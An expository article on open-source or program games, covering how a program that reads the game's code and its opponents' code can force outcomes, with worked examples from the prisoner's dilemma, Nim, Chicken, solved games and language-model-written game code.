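# Controlling a game by reading its code and the code of the other players

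## The setting: a program that is given the code of the game and of the other players

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which each participant's result depends on the others' choices as well as their own. The participants, called players, are usually people or firms, but in the branch described here they are computer programs. The same program can serve both as instructions for a computer and as a file for other programs to read, an idea that Tennenholtz, in *Program Equilibrium*, traces to the mathematician John von Neumann. An opponent with access to the file can therefore study a player's whole strategy before the first move.

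In a program game, each player submits a program, and each program receives the source code of the others before choosing a move. Some authors prefer the term "open-source game", and *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) treats the two names as equivalent. The base game is the game the programs play, with its own moves and payoffs. The central question is how much a program gains from reading the code: which results it can bring about, how it works them out, and what stops it.

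### The game and its players

A game written as code consists of a state and some rules. In noughts and crosses, the state is the contents of the nine squares and whose turn it is. The legal moves are the empty squares. An update rule takes the state and a move and produces the next state. When the game ends, a payoff rule gives each player a number, such as 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and -1 for a loss. A higher payoff is always better for the player who receives it, and it accounts for everything that player cares about.

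A strategy specifies a move for every state in which the player might have to act. A natural way to write one is as a program that takes a state as input and returns a legal move. Much of the literature deals with single-round games, where all players move at once and a table of payoffs fully describes the game.

Programs can also loop forever or return an invalid move. Tennenholtz uses a programming language without loops, so that every program halts, and gives anyone who submits a faulty program a very bad payoff. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) instead restrict the players to a set of programs that each halt when given any other program in the set as input.

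A reader is a program that receives the source code of the game, of its opponents, or of both. The code is useful only if it is a reliable guide to what will happen. A game is closed when the code is reliable in this way, which requires three conditions. First, the code that runs is the code the reader received, so no opponent swaps in another program afterwards and the referee applies the rules as written. Second, nothing outside the game affects it, so no operator stops the machine and no stray signal changes a move. Third, the reader acts only through legal moves, so it cannot edit an opponent's memory or write its own score.

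The first two conditions protect the reader, and the last restricts what it can do. Together they are demanding, since Duclaux and colleagues call even the assumption that each program sees its opponent's exact code a strong one, because in practice players mostly have partial access to each other. The closed game is still the right place to start, because if a reader cannot do something there, it cannot do it by reading and legal play in any other setting.

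### Forcing, responding and punishing

A player can force an outcome if they have a strategy that brings it about whatever the other players do. The most familiar example is a winning strategy, which *Logics for Analyzing Games*, by van Benthem and Klein, describes as a recipe that guarantees a win no matter what the opponent does. A player may also be able to force the outcome into a set X, such as the set of outcomes in which they do not lose, and this set can be large.

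The prisoner's dilemma shows how little a player can sometimes force. Tennenholtz's version has two programmers who each decide whether to open their private disk space to public use. Both prefer that both open it rather than that neither does. Each would like best to keep their own space closed while the other's is open. Opening the space is cooperating and keeping it closed is defecting. With the standard payoffs, the row player's first in each cell, the game looks like this:

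| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2, 2 | -1, 3 |
| **Defect** | 3, -1 | 0, 0 |

Papers use different numbers (*Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* has 5, 3, 1 and 0 where this table has 3, 2, 0 and -1), but the order of the payoffs is always the same, and it creates the dilemma. With this table's payoffs, a player can force a payoff of at least 0 by defecting, but cannot force mutual cooperation, because the other player can always defect.

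A best response is a strategy that gives a player the highest payoff against the other players' strategies. In this game, defection is always the best response, because it earns 3 rather than 2 against a cooperator and 0 rather than -1 against a defector. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, from which no player gains by changing only their own. The only Nash equilibrium in this game is mutual defection, although both players would be better off if they both cooperated and got 2 each.

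In the game of Chicken, the best response depends on the opponent. Two drivers head straight for each other, and each can swerve or keep going. The numbers below rank each player's results from 4 (best) to 1 (worst), so it makes sense to compare them but not to average them.

| | Swerve | Straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Swerve** | 3, 3 | 2, 4 |
| **Straight** | 4, 2 | 1, 1 |

The best response to a driver who swerves is to go straight, which gives a payoff of 4, and the best response to a driver who goes straight is to swerve, which gives 2. Chicken therefore has two Nash equilibria in which neither driver randomises. In each, one driver swerves and the other goes straight, and each driver prefers the equilibrium in which the other swerves.

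The last of the basic concepts is the punishment payoff, the lowest payoff to which the other players can hold a player who responds as well as possible. Tennenholtz calls it the threat point and defines it for player i as

v_i = min over the others' strategies of (max over i's own strategies of i's payoff).

In the prisoner's dilemma, the harshest thing an opponent can do is defect. The best response then earns 0, so the punishment payoff is 0. In Chicken, the harshest thing an opponent can do is go straight. The best response is to swerve, so the punishment payoff is 2 rather than the 1 a player gets in a crash.

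### What reading adds

Reading an opponent's code creates no new moves. It changes the order of two claims. Write s for the player's strategy, t for the opponent's, and X for the set of outcomes that the player wants. A player who has not read the opponent can be sure of X only if

there is an s such that, for every t, the outcome lies in X.

*Beyond Ability* (2026), a work on the logic of power, uses a formula of this form to define what a group of players can enforce. One strategy has to cope with every opponent. For a player who reads first, a weaker condition is enough:

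for every t, there is an s such that the outcome lies in X.

The second claim allows a different reply to each opponent. The first claim implies the second, since a strategy that works against everyone works against each opponent. The reverse does not hold, because there may be no single strategy that works against everyone. The reader is one program, written in advance, that has to face every opponent, but its input includes t, so its move can vary with t.

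Matching pennies has the widest possible gap between what a player can guarantee with a fixed move and what it can guarantee by reading the opponent's program. Two players each show one side of a coin. If the sides are the same, the first player, the matcher, wins 1 from the other; if they differ, the matcher loses 1. A matcher who always shows the same side loses to an opponent who shows the other, so a fixed move guarantees only -1. The matcher can do better by randomising. If it shows heads with probability p, its expected payoff is 2p - 1 against heads and 1 - 2p against tails. The lower of the two is highest at p = 1/2, where both are 0, so an expected payoff of 0 is the most a matcher can guarantee without reading the opponent's program. A matcher who reads the program and works out which side it will show can show the same side and win 1 every time.

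That last step needs an opponent whose move follows from its code. If the opponent's program uses a fair coin that the reader cannot see, the reader learns only the probability, 1/2, and not the move. The reader's expected payoff then falls back to 0. Lecture notes from Stanford CS221, a course on artificial intelligence, likewise say that revealing a randomised strategy reveals the probabilities but not the particular action. The central theorem on two-person zero-sum games, in which one side's gain is the other's loss, describes this situation. As *Game Theory, Alive* (Karlin and Peres, 2015) puts it, each player can guarantee a certain expected amount even if the other knows their strategy. A strictly closed game has no hidden coin, because the coin would be an outside influence. A program there has to draw its "random" numbers from a generator whose starting value is part of the code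 or the state, so the reader can compute them too.

The benefit of the change of order varies a good deal from game to game. In the prisoner's dilemma, the guaranteed payoff is 0 with or without reading, and defection is always the best response to a fixed move, so a program that reads the code of an opponent with a fixed move learns nothing it can use. In Chicken, the guaranteed payoff also stays the same, at 2, but reading helps because a program that reads its opponent's code gets 4 against an opponent that swerves and 2 against one that goes straight. No fixed move achieves both.

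Cooperative game theory, which studies what groups of players can secure by acting together, has names for the two orders. Aumann (1961), in *The Core of a Cooperative Game Without Side Payments*, calls a group alpha-effective for a list of payoffs if it has one joint strategy that gives every member at least the listed amount, whatever the outsiders do. The group is beta-effective if, for each strategy of the outsiders, it has some joint strategy that gives every member at least that amount. Chakrabarti, Gilles and Mallozzi (2024), in *A Generalised λ-Core Concept for Normal Form Games*, explain that under alpha the group moves first and the outsiders respond in the way that is worst for it, while under beta the outsiders move first and the group responds. A reader is in the beta position even if nobody has moved yet, because the opponent's code already fixes the opponent's strategy. The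 punishment payoff also has the beta order, because the others settle on a strategy and the player then responds. The most a reader can guarantee itself against opponents that do not read its code is therefore its punishment payoff.

Aumann also notes that, by von Neumann's theorem, the distinction disappears for two players once they may randomise, which agrees with the hidden coin above. With three players it remains, as his example shows. Players 1 and 2 jointly choose the first or second row, and player 3 chooses the first or second column. If row and column are both the first, player 1 gets 1 and player 2 gets -1. If both are the second, player 1 gets -1 and player 2 gets 1. Otherwise players 1 and 2 both get 0. Players 1 and 2 want to make sure that neither of them gets less than 0.

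They can if they know player 3's strategy. If player 3 picks the first column with probability q, they pick the first row with probability 1 - q, and the gains and losses cancel. But no single mixture works against every strategy, since they must never play the first row against the first column and always play it against the second. So in this game, reading player 3's probabilities is valuable even when they can't see the coin.

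*Intelligence in Strategic Games* (Naumov and Yuan, 2019) builds a logic around the second order of claims. Its main example is the Battle of the Atlantic in the Second World War, in which the Allies chose routes for convoys, the Germans chose routes for submarines, and the Germans won if the routes crossed. This is a game of matching pennies, so neither side had a strategy that guaranteed victory without knowing the other's choice. But at almost any moment from 1941 to 1943, at least one side was reading the other's messages, which gave it such a strategy.

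In their variant of the story, there are three routes, mines block one of them, and the British know where the submarine is but not where the mines are. If the submarine takes route 2 and the mines are on route 1, route 3 is safe, but the British know only that a safe route exists and cannot tell which one it is. Knowing the opponent's move is not enough without knowing the state of the game, so the reader in a closed game needs the code and state of the game as well as the code of its opponents.

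Strong control here means the ability to bring about an outcome of one's choice against every opponent program that the game allows. The term is not established; the closest established notions are the two kinds of effectiveness. A program can have strong control over one aspect of the outcome but not another. The reading matcher, for example, has strong control over who wins, but not over whether the coins show heads or tails, because the opponent picks the side. In the prisoner's dilemma, reading code cannot give a program strong control over mutual cooperation, because one allowed opponent always defects.

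### Who reads whom

How far strong control extends depends on who can read whose code. In the simplest case, a program can read only the game's code. It knows the rules and the state and can calculate as far ahead as its computing power allows, but it knows nothing about the opponent. It can therefore rely only on what it can force against any opponent, in the first order of claims.

In the next case, one player also reads the other's code. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) studies a version in which one player can give up some of its payoff to run the other's code in advance and learn its move. The paper assumes that the other player either does not find out about the simulation or cannot react to it. This assumption makes the second order of claims available, because it keeps the opponent's strategy fixed while the reader looks for a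 reply. Whoever writes the opponent's code can still anticipate a reader and write the code accordingly.

When all the players read each other, neither order applies as it stands, because every strategy may depend on all the others. Defining the strategies directly as reactions to each other's moves does not work. *Opinion-Guided Layered Strategies for Decentralized Coordination* (2026) describes such a pair of strategies as an abstract specification with no mechanism to realise it. Source code is a better input than a move because it exists before either program runs. Duclaux and colleagues write run(π₁ ‖ π₂) for the move that program π₁ returns when it receives π₂, and the result of the game is the pair run(π₁ ‖ π₂), run(π₂ ‖ π₁).

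That pair exists only if both computations finish. In matching pennies, suppose the matcher's program copies whatever its opponent will show, and the opponent's program shows the opposite of whatever the matcher will show. No pair of moves satisfies both rules. If each program begins by running the other, neither ever returns a move. *Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023) points out this failure for programs in general. So the two players cannot both have strong control over who wins, however well they read each other's code.

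Conitzer and Oesterheld recommend taking the perspective of the people who submit the programs. For them, choosing a program is an ordinary move in a larger game, the program game, and the usual concepts apply unchanged. A Nash equilibrium of the program game is a program equilibrium, and in the prisoner's dilemma it can consist of two programs that cooperate.

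## Reading the rules: which outcomes can be forced, and how turns limit this

A program that has the game's code but not the other players' code can count only on the outcomes it can force. If the game is finite, the players move one at a time, and everyone sees the whole state, the program can find these outcomes by backward induction, working back from the final positions to the opening.

### Backward induction

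Let X be the set of outcomes the reader wants. The algorithm marks a state "yes" if the reader can force an outcome in X from there, and "no" otherwise.

1. Mark each finished state "yes" if its outcome lies in X, and "no" otherwise.
2. Find an unmarked state whose possible next states all have marks. If it is the reader's turn, mark the state "yes" if at least one legal move leads to a "yes". If it is another player's turn, mark it "yes" only if every legal move does.
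3. Repeat step 2 until the starting state has a mark.

If the starting state gets a "yes", the reader can force X by always moving to another "yes" state. The other players cannot prevent this, because every move they can make from a "yes" state also leads to a "yes" state. For two-player games that always have a winner, *Massively Parallel Proof-Number Search for Impartial Games and Beyond* (2025) gives a shorter version of the rule, in which a position is a win for the player to move if at least one move leaves the opponent in a losing position, and a loss if every move leaves the opponent in a winning one.

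The program marks each state once, however many sequences of moves lead to it. In noughts and crosses, the nine squares can be filled in 362,880 different orders, but only 5,478 positions can arise.

Economists often run the same procedure with payoffs instead of marks, assuming that each player picks the move that is best for itself. The resulting prediction can differ from what a player can force. Suppose the reader can stop the game and get 1, or hand the choice to an opponent. The opponent then either gives the reader 3 and itself 2, or gives the reader 0 and itself 1. A sensible opponent picks the first option, so the prediction is that the reader hands over the choice and gets 3. But the reader can force only 1, because the rules allow a foolish or spiteful opponent to pick the second option.

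### Zermelo's result

If two players with strictly opposed interests alternate moves in a finite game with no chance or hidden information, either one of them can force a win or each can force at least a draw. When the first player cannot force a win, backward induction labels the starting state "no" for that goal, and the second player can always keep the game in "no" states. The same holds with the roles reversed, so if neither player can force a win, each can stop the other from winning.

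Textbooks credit this result to Ernst Zermelo's 1913 paper on chess. *Zermelo and the Early History of Game Theory* (Schwalbe and Walker, 1997), which includes a translation of the paper, shows that he did not use backward induction, though many textbooks say he did. Zermelo allowed games to go on forever and counted those as draws. He was more interested in how long a forced win can take, and he argued that it never takes more moves than the game has positions. If a position came up twice on the way to a win, he reasoned, the winner could have won sooner by making the second visit's move on the first visit.

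Dénes König objected in 1927 that the loser might not play the same way both times when a position repeated. László Kalmár answered this objection soon afterwards by proving that a player who can force a win can do so without repeating a position. His work also applies to a program analyzing a game in which states can repeat. The program marks each state as a win or a loss as soon as its next states determine which it is, and any states that never get a mark are draws.

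Zermelo's result also limits what a program can gain from reading its opponent's code. In the games it covers, if the program has a winning answer to every opponent strategy, then the opponent has no strategy that prevents a win, so the program must have one strategy that always wins. Matching pennies is different, because the matcher could answer every opponent strategy but had no single strategy that worked against all of them. Where Zermelo's result applies, reading the opponent's code helps only against opponents that make mistakes and does not let the program guarantee anything more.

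### Nim: the same knowledge on either side of the table

In Nim, two players take turns removing any number of stones from one heap, and whoever takes the last stone wins. Heaps of 3, 4 and 5 allow only 4 × 5 × 6 = 120 combinations of heap sizes, so backward induction is easy. Another, shorter method is to write the heaps in binary and add each column without carrying, so that two 1s make 0.

| Heap | Fours | Twos | Ones |
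|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| **Sum** | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The sum is 010, or 2. The player to move loses if the sum is 0 and wins otherwise. If the sum is 0, any move changes exactly one heap, which changes at least one column, so the sum is no longer 0. If the sum is not 0, some heap has a 1 in the leftmost column where the sum has a 1, and the player can always shrink that heap so that every column comes out at 0. The game ends with no stones and a sum of 0, so the player who keeps leaving a sum of 0 takes the last stone.

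With heaps of 3, 4 and 5, the only winning move is to take 2 stones from the heap of 3. This leaves heaps of 1, 4 and 5, which are 001, 100 and 101 in binary, and their nim-sum is 0.

Suppose the reader is instead the player who must move at 1, 4, 5. It has ten legal moves, and for each one the opponent has exactly one reply that restores the sum of 0.

| The reader leaves | The opponent leaves |
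|---|---|
| 0, 4, 5 | 0, 4, 4 |
| 1, 3, 5 | 1, 3, 2 |
| 1, 2, 5 | 1, 2, 3 |
| 1, 1, 5 | 1, 1, 0 |
| 1, 0, 5 | 1, 0, 1 |
| 1, 4, 4 | 0, 4, 4 |
| 1, 4, 3 | 1, 2, 3 |
| 1, 4, 2 | 1, 3, 2 |
| 1, 4, 1 | 1, 0, 1 |
| 1, 4, 0 | 1, 1, 0 |

The reader cannot force a win, even though it knows everything about the game. It can win only if the opponent misses one of these replies.

### How turns limit control

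The two Nim positions differ only in whose turn it is relative to the sum. The number of moves per turn also matters. Perfect play in ordinary noughts and crosses leads to a draw, but a player who could mark two squares per turn would win on their second turn. They would first take the centre and one other square. The opponent could block only one of the four lines through the centre, and the player would then complete another.

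Being allowed to pass can also change who wins. A reader to move at 1, 4, 5 who could pass once would win, because the opponent would then have to move from a losing position. If the opponent could also pass once, it could pass in reply, and the reader would lose.

In Go, two players place stones on a grid to surround territory. Either may pass at any time, and two passes in a row end the game. *Solving Go under Positional Superko* (Kharma and Schintke, 2026) describes a position on a nine-point board in which Black has just passed. Black could capture every white stone, so a standard analysis gives Black all nine points. But White also passes, which ends the game at once with three points each. White then wins because it receives 4.5 points in this example for moving second, so Black lost a winning position by passing.

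Under the repetition ban that Kharma and Schintke study, a player may not place a stone that recreates any earlier position of the whole board. Whether a move is legal therefore depends on the game's history, so a program has to treat that history as part of the state. On a board of 4 by 7 points, Black can win all 28 points under a simpler repetition rule but can force a margin of only 12 under this one. In one line of play on a 1 by 12 board, Black has to sacrifice three stones to win, only to change which positions can recur later.

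The number of moves and turns also limits how many final positions a player can choose from. A player with at most b legal moves on each of T turns has at most b^T plans, meaning sequences of its own moves. Against an opponent with a fixed, deterministic program, each plan leads to one final position. A player with two options on each of three turns can therefore reach at most 2³ = 8 final positions, and if the game has ten, at least two are out of reach. In Connect Four, where players drop discs into seven columns and each has at most 21 turns, the limit is 7²¹, or about 5.6 × 10¹⁷.

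The opponent's moves reduce this choice, and W. Ross Ashby's *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956) describes by how much. Cybernetics is the study of control in machines and living things. In the table below, the opponent moves first, the reader sees the move and replies, and the letters stand for outcomes.

| Opponent's move | Reply A | Reply B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | w | x |
| 2 | x | w |
| 3 | y | z |
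| 4 | z | y |

By replying A, B, A, B to the four moves, the reader can limit the outcome to w or y. It cannot guarantee a single outcome, because each outcome appears at most once in each column, so two replies can produce it against at most two of the opponent's four moves. In any table like this, if the opponent has d moves and the reader has r replies, the reader cannot reduce the number of possible outcomes below d/r. Ashby called this the law of requisite variety. To guarantee a chosen outcome, the reader needs at least as many replies as the opponent has moves.

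The law holds if the reader replies after seeing the opponent's move and the same reply never gives the same outcome against two different moves. If reply A broke the second condition by giving w in every row, that one reply would be enough for complete control. Matching pennies meets both conditions when the matcher can read its opponent's program, and the matcher's two replies to the opponent's two moves are just enough to choose the winner. Shortfalls add up over repeated rounds, so if the players go through the table above ten times, the reader cannot reduce the number of possible records of play below 2¹⁰ = 1,024.

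### Dice with a known seed

Dice normally stop a player from forcing a particular result. Backward induction can treat chance as an extra player that picks each face with probability 1/6, but it then gives an average payoff instead of a guarantee. But in a closed game, the dice have to come from a generator, a formula that turns one number into the next. Anyone who has the formula and the starting number, or seed, can work out every roll in advance.

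A generator might multiply the current number by 5, add 3 and keep the remainder after division by 16. Each roll is 1 plus the remainder when the new number is divided by 6. With a seed of 11, the next four numbers are 10, 5, 12 and 15, which give rolls of 5, 6, 1 and 4.

Suppose a player can roll a die as often as they like and bank the total, but loses it all on a 1. After rolling 5 and 6, the player has 11. Without the seed, rolling once more looks worthwhile, because the expected total is (5 × 11 + 20)/6 = 12.5. A reader with the seed knows that the next roll is a 1, so it banks the 11, and the opponent's turn then starts with the 1. For this reader the game is as deterministic as Nim, because each roll has only one possible result. The reader still may not be able to force a win, since the coming rolls may all be bad. The game's code also doesn't reveal random numbers that the opponent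 generates privately.

### When a program cannot work out the answer

Backward induction solves every finite game in principle, but a game can have far too many positions for this to be practical. *Strongly Solving 7 × 6 Connect-Four on Consumer Grade Hardware* (2025) reports that a board with seven columns has about 27 million positions with three rows, 2.3 billion with four and 113 billion with five.

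A large number of positions does not by itself make a game hard. The mathematician Aviezri Fraenkel points out that moderate games of Nim can have more possible moves than chess, but the binary sum gives the winning move at once. Chess might conceivably have a similar shortcut.

Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved in 1981 that chess on an n by n board is complete for exponential time, meaning it is among the hardest problems that programs can solve in exponentially growing time. Any method that works for all board sizes must therefore take exponentially long on some positions, and this does not depend on any unproved conjecture. *Go Complexities* notes that a similar result holds for Go under Japanese rules, but that the difficulty varies with the rules. Neither theorem applies directly to a standard board, because its fixed size makes the table of answers finite, though enormous.

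In a game with infinitely many possible moves, a player can have a winning strategy that no program can carry out. Michael Rabin found an example in 1957, and *Undecidable problems* (Poonen, 2012) gives a short proof. The proof uses a set S of whole numbers whose members a program can list. Infinitely many whole numbers lie outside S, but no program can list an infinite collection of them. Let g(1), g(2), g(3) and so on be a computable list of the members of S.

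Player A picks a number x₁, player B picks x₂, and A picks x₃. A wins if x₁ + x₂ = g(x₃). If the sum is in S, A can find a winning x₃ by going through the values of g. B therefore needs a sum outside S, and one is always available because infinitely many numbers lie outside S. If a program could choose B's winning number for every x₁, running it for x₁ = 1, 2, 3 and so on would list sums that are all outside S and grow without limit. No program can produce such a list, so no program can find B's winning move every time, even though B can read all the rules and knows that a winning move exists.

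James Jones showed in 1982 that ordinary arithmetic can produce such games. In his games, players take turns choosing whole numbers for the variables in a polynomial, and the last player to move wins if the result is 0. In *Computational complexity of winning strategies in two player polynomial games*, Jones (1991) recalls that a game with six moves may have no computable winning strategy, and proves that a game with four may have none that runs in polynomial time. In *Computational Playability of Backward-Induction Solutions and Nash Equilibria*, Tashiro (1997) constructs a two-stage game with computable payoffs in which no program can carry out backward induction.

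The rules of a game can also be rich enough to run any computer program. Churchill, Biderman and Herrick showed this in 2019 for the card game *Magic: The Gathering*. Using legal tournament decks, they built a position in which the cards carry out the steps of any chosen computation, and the first player wins if and only if the computation stops. Alan Turing proved that no program can decide, for every computation, whether it will stop. So no program can work out the result of every such position, even though the players have no real choices left.

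A limit on the number of turns often makes such questions answerable. Poonen describes chess on an infinite board, where a program given n can decide whether White can force checkmate within n moves. In a fully visible game with finitely many positions, the only obstacle is the size of the search. Poonen notes that when information is hidden, some team games are undecidable even with finitely many positions.

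### Which large games have solutions

A game can be solved to several degrees. Takizawa (2023), in *Othello is Solved*, calls a game ultra-weakly solved if we know its result under perfect play but not how to achieve it. A weak solution adds a practical strategy that secures that result from the opening position, and a strong solution gives the result from every position that can arise.

Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues weakly solved checkers in 2007, and Takizawa later weakly solved Othello, which has about 10²⁸ positions. Both games are draws. Takizawa's program looks up its moves in a table until 36 empty squares remain and then calculates the rest. Connect Four is a win for the first player, and since 2025 consumer hardware can compute a strong solution for the standard board. *Strongly Solving 2048 4x3* (2025) solves a single-player game of numbered tiles on a board slightly smaller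 than the usual one.

That paper, from October 2025, still lists chess and full-size Go as unsolved. Kharma and Schintke had solved Go on boards of up to 30 points by October 2026, but a full board has 361.

A weak solution guarantees the original result against any replies, but it need not include the best response to a mistake (*Semi-Strongly solved*, 2024). A program that uses a weak solution may therefore accept a draw in a position it could have won.

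### Language models that write the game's code

All of this assumes that the program has the rules as code, but often there is only a written description. In *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) used a language model to turn such descriptions into code. They gave Gemini 2.5 Pro, then Google's leading model, the written rules of a game and records of five games played with random moves. The model wrote a Python program with the legal moves, the effect of each move and the payoffs. Automatic tests compared this program with the records, and the model corrected its errors until every test passed or it ran out of attempts.

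A standard planning algorithm, Monte Carlo tree search, then chose the moves. It simulates many games from the current position and concentrates on the moves that have done well so far. This makes it practical in games too large for backward induction, but it produces estimates rather than guarantees.

Lehrach and colleagues report that the combination matched or beat Gemini 2.5 Pro playing directly in nine of ten games. The detailed results are less uniform for the five games without hidden information. The table gives wins per 100 games when moving first, then when moving second. The last column covers matches against the same kind of planner using the game's true code.

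| Game | Wins against Gemini | Of these, forfeits | Wins against true-code planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backgammon | 100, 100 | 100, 100 | 8, 7 |
| Connect Four | 100, 100 | 2, 1 | 69, 28 |
| Noughts and crosses | 5, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Generalised noughts and crosses | 89, 93 | 0, 0 | 88, 37 |
| Generalised chess | 100, 100 | 92, 97 | 18, 49 |

Gemini forfeited when it failed to make a legal move, and the test did not show it which moves were legal. All the backgammon wins and nearly all the chess wins came from these forfeits, so they are weak evidence about planning. Connect Four and generalised noughts and crosses are much better evidence, because the planner won almost all of those games through play rather than forfeits. The paper's main text says that neither the planner nor the true-code planner clearly won in any game when they played each other, but the backgammon figures contradict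 this. The Connect Four figures also show how much turn order matters, with 69 wins moving first and 28 moving second.

The method did worst on the card game gin rummy, where the code predicted fewer than 80% of the test transitions correctly. *AutoHarness* (2026) argues that writing out the whole game takes more work than necessary when a fairly simple strategy is enough, as the binary sum is for Nim.

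Code can pass every test and still miss a rule that often decides games between competent players. In *When a Verified World Model Still Loses*, Aguilar Martín (2026) first reproduced the basic result, beating direct play 29–1 in Connect Four. He then added a tie-break to a small board game. It decided only 2.5% of random games but about half of the games between competent players. A model that never learned of the tie-break wrote code that passed all the tests. A planner using an equivalent program won 40.4% of its games, while a planner with the full rules won 49.5%.

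If a rule comes up in a share r of random games, the chance that it never comes up in N random games is (1 - r)^N. For r = 0.025, that chance is 88% for five games and 8% for a hundred. Showing the model more examples did not help, even when they included the tie-break. It translated the rules it was given into code but did not infer the missing one. A reader in a closed game avoids this problem because it has the code that the referee will run.

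## Reading an opponent that cannot read back

A program that has only the rules of a game must allow for every legal reply. If it also has its opponent's code, but the opponent does not have the program's code, it needs to allow only for the replies that the opponent's code produces. The opponent can still react to the program's moves, but only by a fixed rule, so the program can treat the opponent as part of the game's update rule and solve the two-player game as a one-player planning problem.

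The plan is simplest against an opponent that draws every move from the same probabilities, whatever has happened so far. Burkov and Chaib-draa (2013) call this behaviour stationary in *Repeated games for multiagent systems*. The reader only has to find the best reply to those probabilities. Most opponents have some memory, so the reader also has to consider how each move will affect later moves.

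### Planning against known code

A common model of an opponent with memory is the finite automaton. Neyman's *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata* defines an automaton as having a finite number of internal states. Its current state determines its action, and that state and the other players' actions together determine its next state. Tit-for-tat, a well-known program for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. It needs two states, "about to cooperate" and "about to defect".

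To find a best response to such an opponent, the reader takes four steps.

1. List the opponent's internal states, meaning everything in its memory that can affect a later move.
2. Pair each internal state with each state of the game.
3. For each pair and each of the reader's own legal moves, use the opponent's code to work out the opponent's move, the payoff and the next pair.
4. Work back from the end of the game. The value of a pair is the highest total, over the reader's moves, of the payoff now and the value of the next pair.

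This method is dynamic programming because it solves each smaller problem once and reuses the answer. It is backward induction without the opponent's choices.

### Ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma

Suppose the reader plays ten rounds against tit-for-tat at the standard payoffs and wants the highest total. The state of the game is just the number of rounds left. Write C(k) for the most the reader can earn in the last k rounds if tit-for-tat is about to cooperate, and D(k) for the most it can earn if tit-for-tat is about to defect. Then

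C(k) = max(2 + C(k-1), 3 + D(k-1))

D(k) = max(-1 + C(k-1), 0 + D(k-1))

with C(0) = D(0) = 0. In each line, the first option is to cooperate and the second is to defect.

| Rounds left | C(k) | D(k) | Best move if tit-for-tat is about to cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0 | Defect |
| 2 | 5 | 2 | Cooperate |
| 3 | 7 | 4 | Cooperate |
| 10 | 21 | 18 | Cooperate |

The best plan is to cooperate nine times and defect in the last round, which earns 9 × 2 + 3 = 21 points. Defecting earlier gains 1 point but loses 3 in the next round, when the reader has to cooperate with a defector to restore cooperation. Always cooperating earns 20 points, and always defecting earns 3, all in the first round. The reader can find the best plan by calculating 20 values instead of checking all 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible plans.

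The reader has to know when the game ends to earn the last point. Lecture slides from the University of Illinois, *Rationality and Complexity*, consider automata with fewer states than the game has rounds. While the reader cooperates, it sees the same thing every round, so an automaton needs ten states to count to the tenth round. With nine or fewer, it can earn at most 20 points, which a one-state automaton can earn by always cooperating. A reader in a closed game doesn't have to count, because the game's state includes the round number.

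If the game has no fixed end, the reader instead needs to know the probability g that the game continues after each round. Burkov and Chaib-draa consider an opponent called grim trigger, which cooperates until the other player defects and then defects forever. Against it, permanent cooperation earns 2/(1 - g) on average, while immediate defection earns 3, so cooperation is at least as good when g is 1/3 or more.

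### Why reading differs from learning by trial

Grim trigger shows the advantage of reading an opponent's code instead of experimenting. Over ten rounds, the best response is again to cooperate nine times and then defect, which earns 21 points. A player without the code might defect in the first round to find out which strategy it faces. It gets 3 points for that round, but grim trigger then defects in the other nine, where the player can earn at most 0, so its total is at most 3.

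Cooperating first avoids the punishment but reveals very little, because until the player defects, grim trigger behaves exactly like a program that always cooperates. The best plan against a program that always cooperates is to defect ten times and earn 30. In the table below, the player cooperates until a chosen round, defects in that round, and plays as well as possible after seeing the reaction.

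| First defection | Total against grim trigger | Total against a constant cooperator |
|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 3 | 30 |
| Round 4 | 9 | 27 |
| Round 7 | 15 | 24 |
| Round 10 | 21 | 21 |
| Reader with the code | 21 | 30 |

If the opponent is grim trigger with probability 1/3 and a constant cooperator otherwise, a player that cannot read its code earns 21 points on average, whichever round it first defects in. Reading the code raises the average to (21 + 30 + 30)/3 = 27, a gain of 6 points.

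In *Optimality and Domination in Repeated Games with Bounded Players*, Fortnow and Whang call opponents like grim trigger "vengeful". They give a learner a grace period, then compare it only with players that made the same moves during that period. By this standard, a program can learn to play optimally against any finite automaton. But a learner also meets the standard if it provokes grim trigger in the first round and defects from then on, since it can do no better after that mistake.

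Even with a grace period, learning can take a long time. Fortnow and Whang describe an automaton that defects until the other player makes a secret sequence of moves, and then cooperates for as long as the other player defects. With n states, the secret can be n - 1 moves long, and for any learner there is a secret that it will not enter in its first 2ⁿ⁻¹ moves. With 21 states, that is more than a million moves, while a player that reads the automaton's code can enter the secret in 20.

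Their example of a secret is cooperate, defect, cooperate, cooperate, defect. At the standard payoffs, the reader loses 3 points entering it, because the reader cooperates three times with a defector. It then earns 3 in each remaining round, so its total after ten rounds is -3 + 5 × 3 = 12, compared with 0 for a player that always defects.

Learning is much easier in matching pennies. The matcher can win 1 in every round whatever the opponent shows, so the opponent cannot reward or punish earlier moves. Fortnow and Whang give a method that learns to beat any finite automaton in this game, and the number of rounds it needs grows only polynomially with the automaton's size. Reading the opponent's code therefore saves the most time in games where the opponent can punish a player for experimenting.

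### Coin flips and probabilities

Dynamic programming also works against an opponent that randomises, provided the reader averages over the opponent's possible moves. As in matching pennies, the reader can earn more if it predicts the coin flips than if it knows only their probabilities.

Suppose an opponent in rock-paper-scissors plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. A win scores 1, a loss -1 and a tie 0. Against this opponent, rock scores 1/4 - 1/4 = 0 on average, paper scores 1/2 - 1/4 = 1/4, and scissors scores 1/4 - 1/2 = -1/4. A reader that has only the probabilities does best by playing paper every round, which scores about 250 points in 1,000 rounds. A reader that also has the seed of the opponent's random number generator can predict every move and scores 1,000. The gap is widest when the opponent plays all three moves equally often, because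 a reader with only the probabilities then scores 0 on average.

*Repeated Matching Pennies with Limited Randomness* (2011) treats random bits as a scarce resource and also considers pseudorandom generators. If the seed is hidden and the reader lacks the computing power to predict the sequence, the reader again knows only the probabilities.

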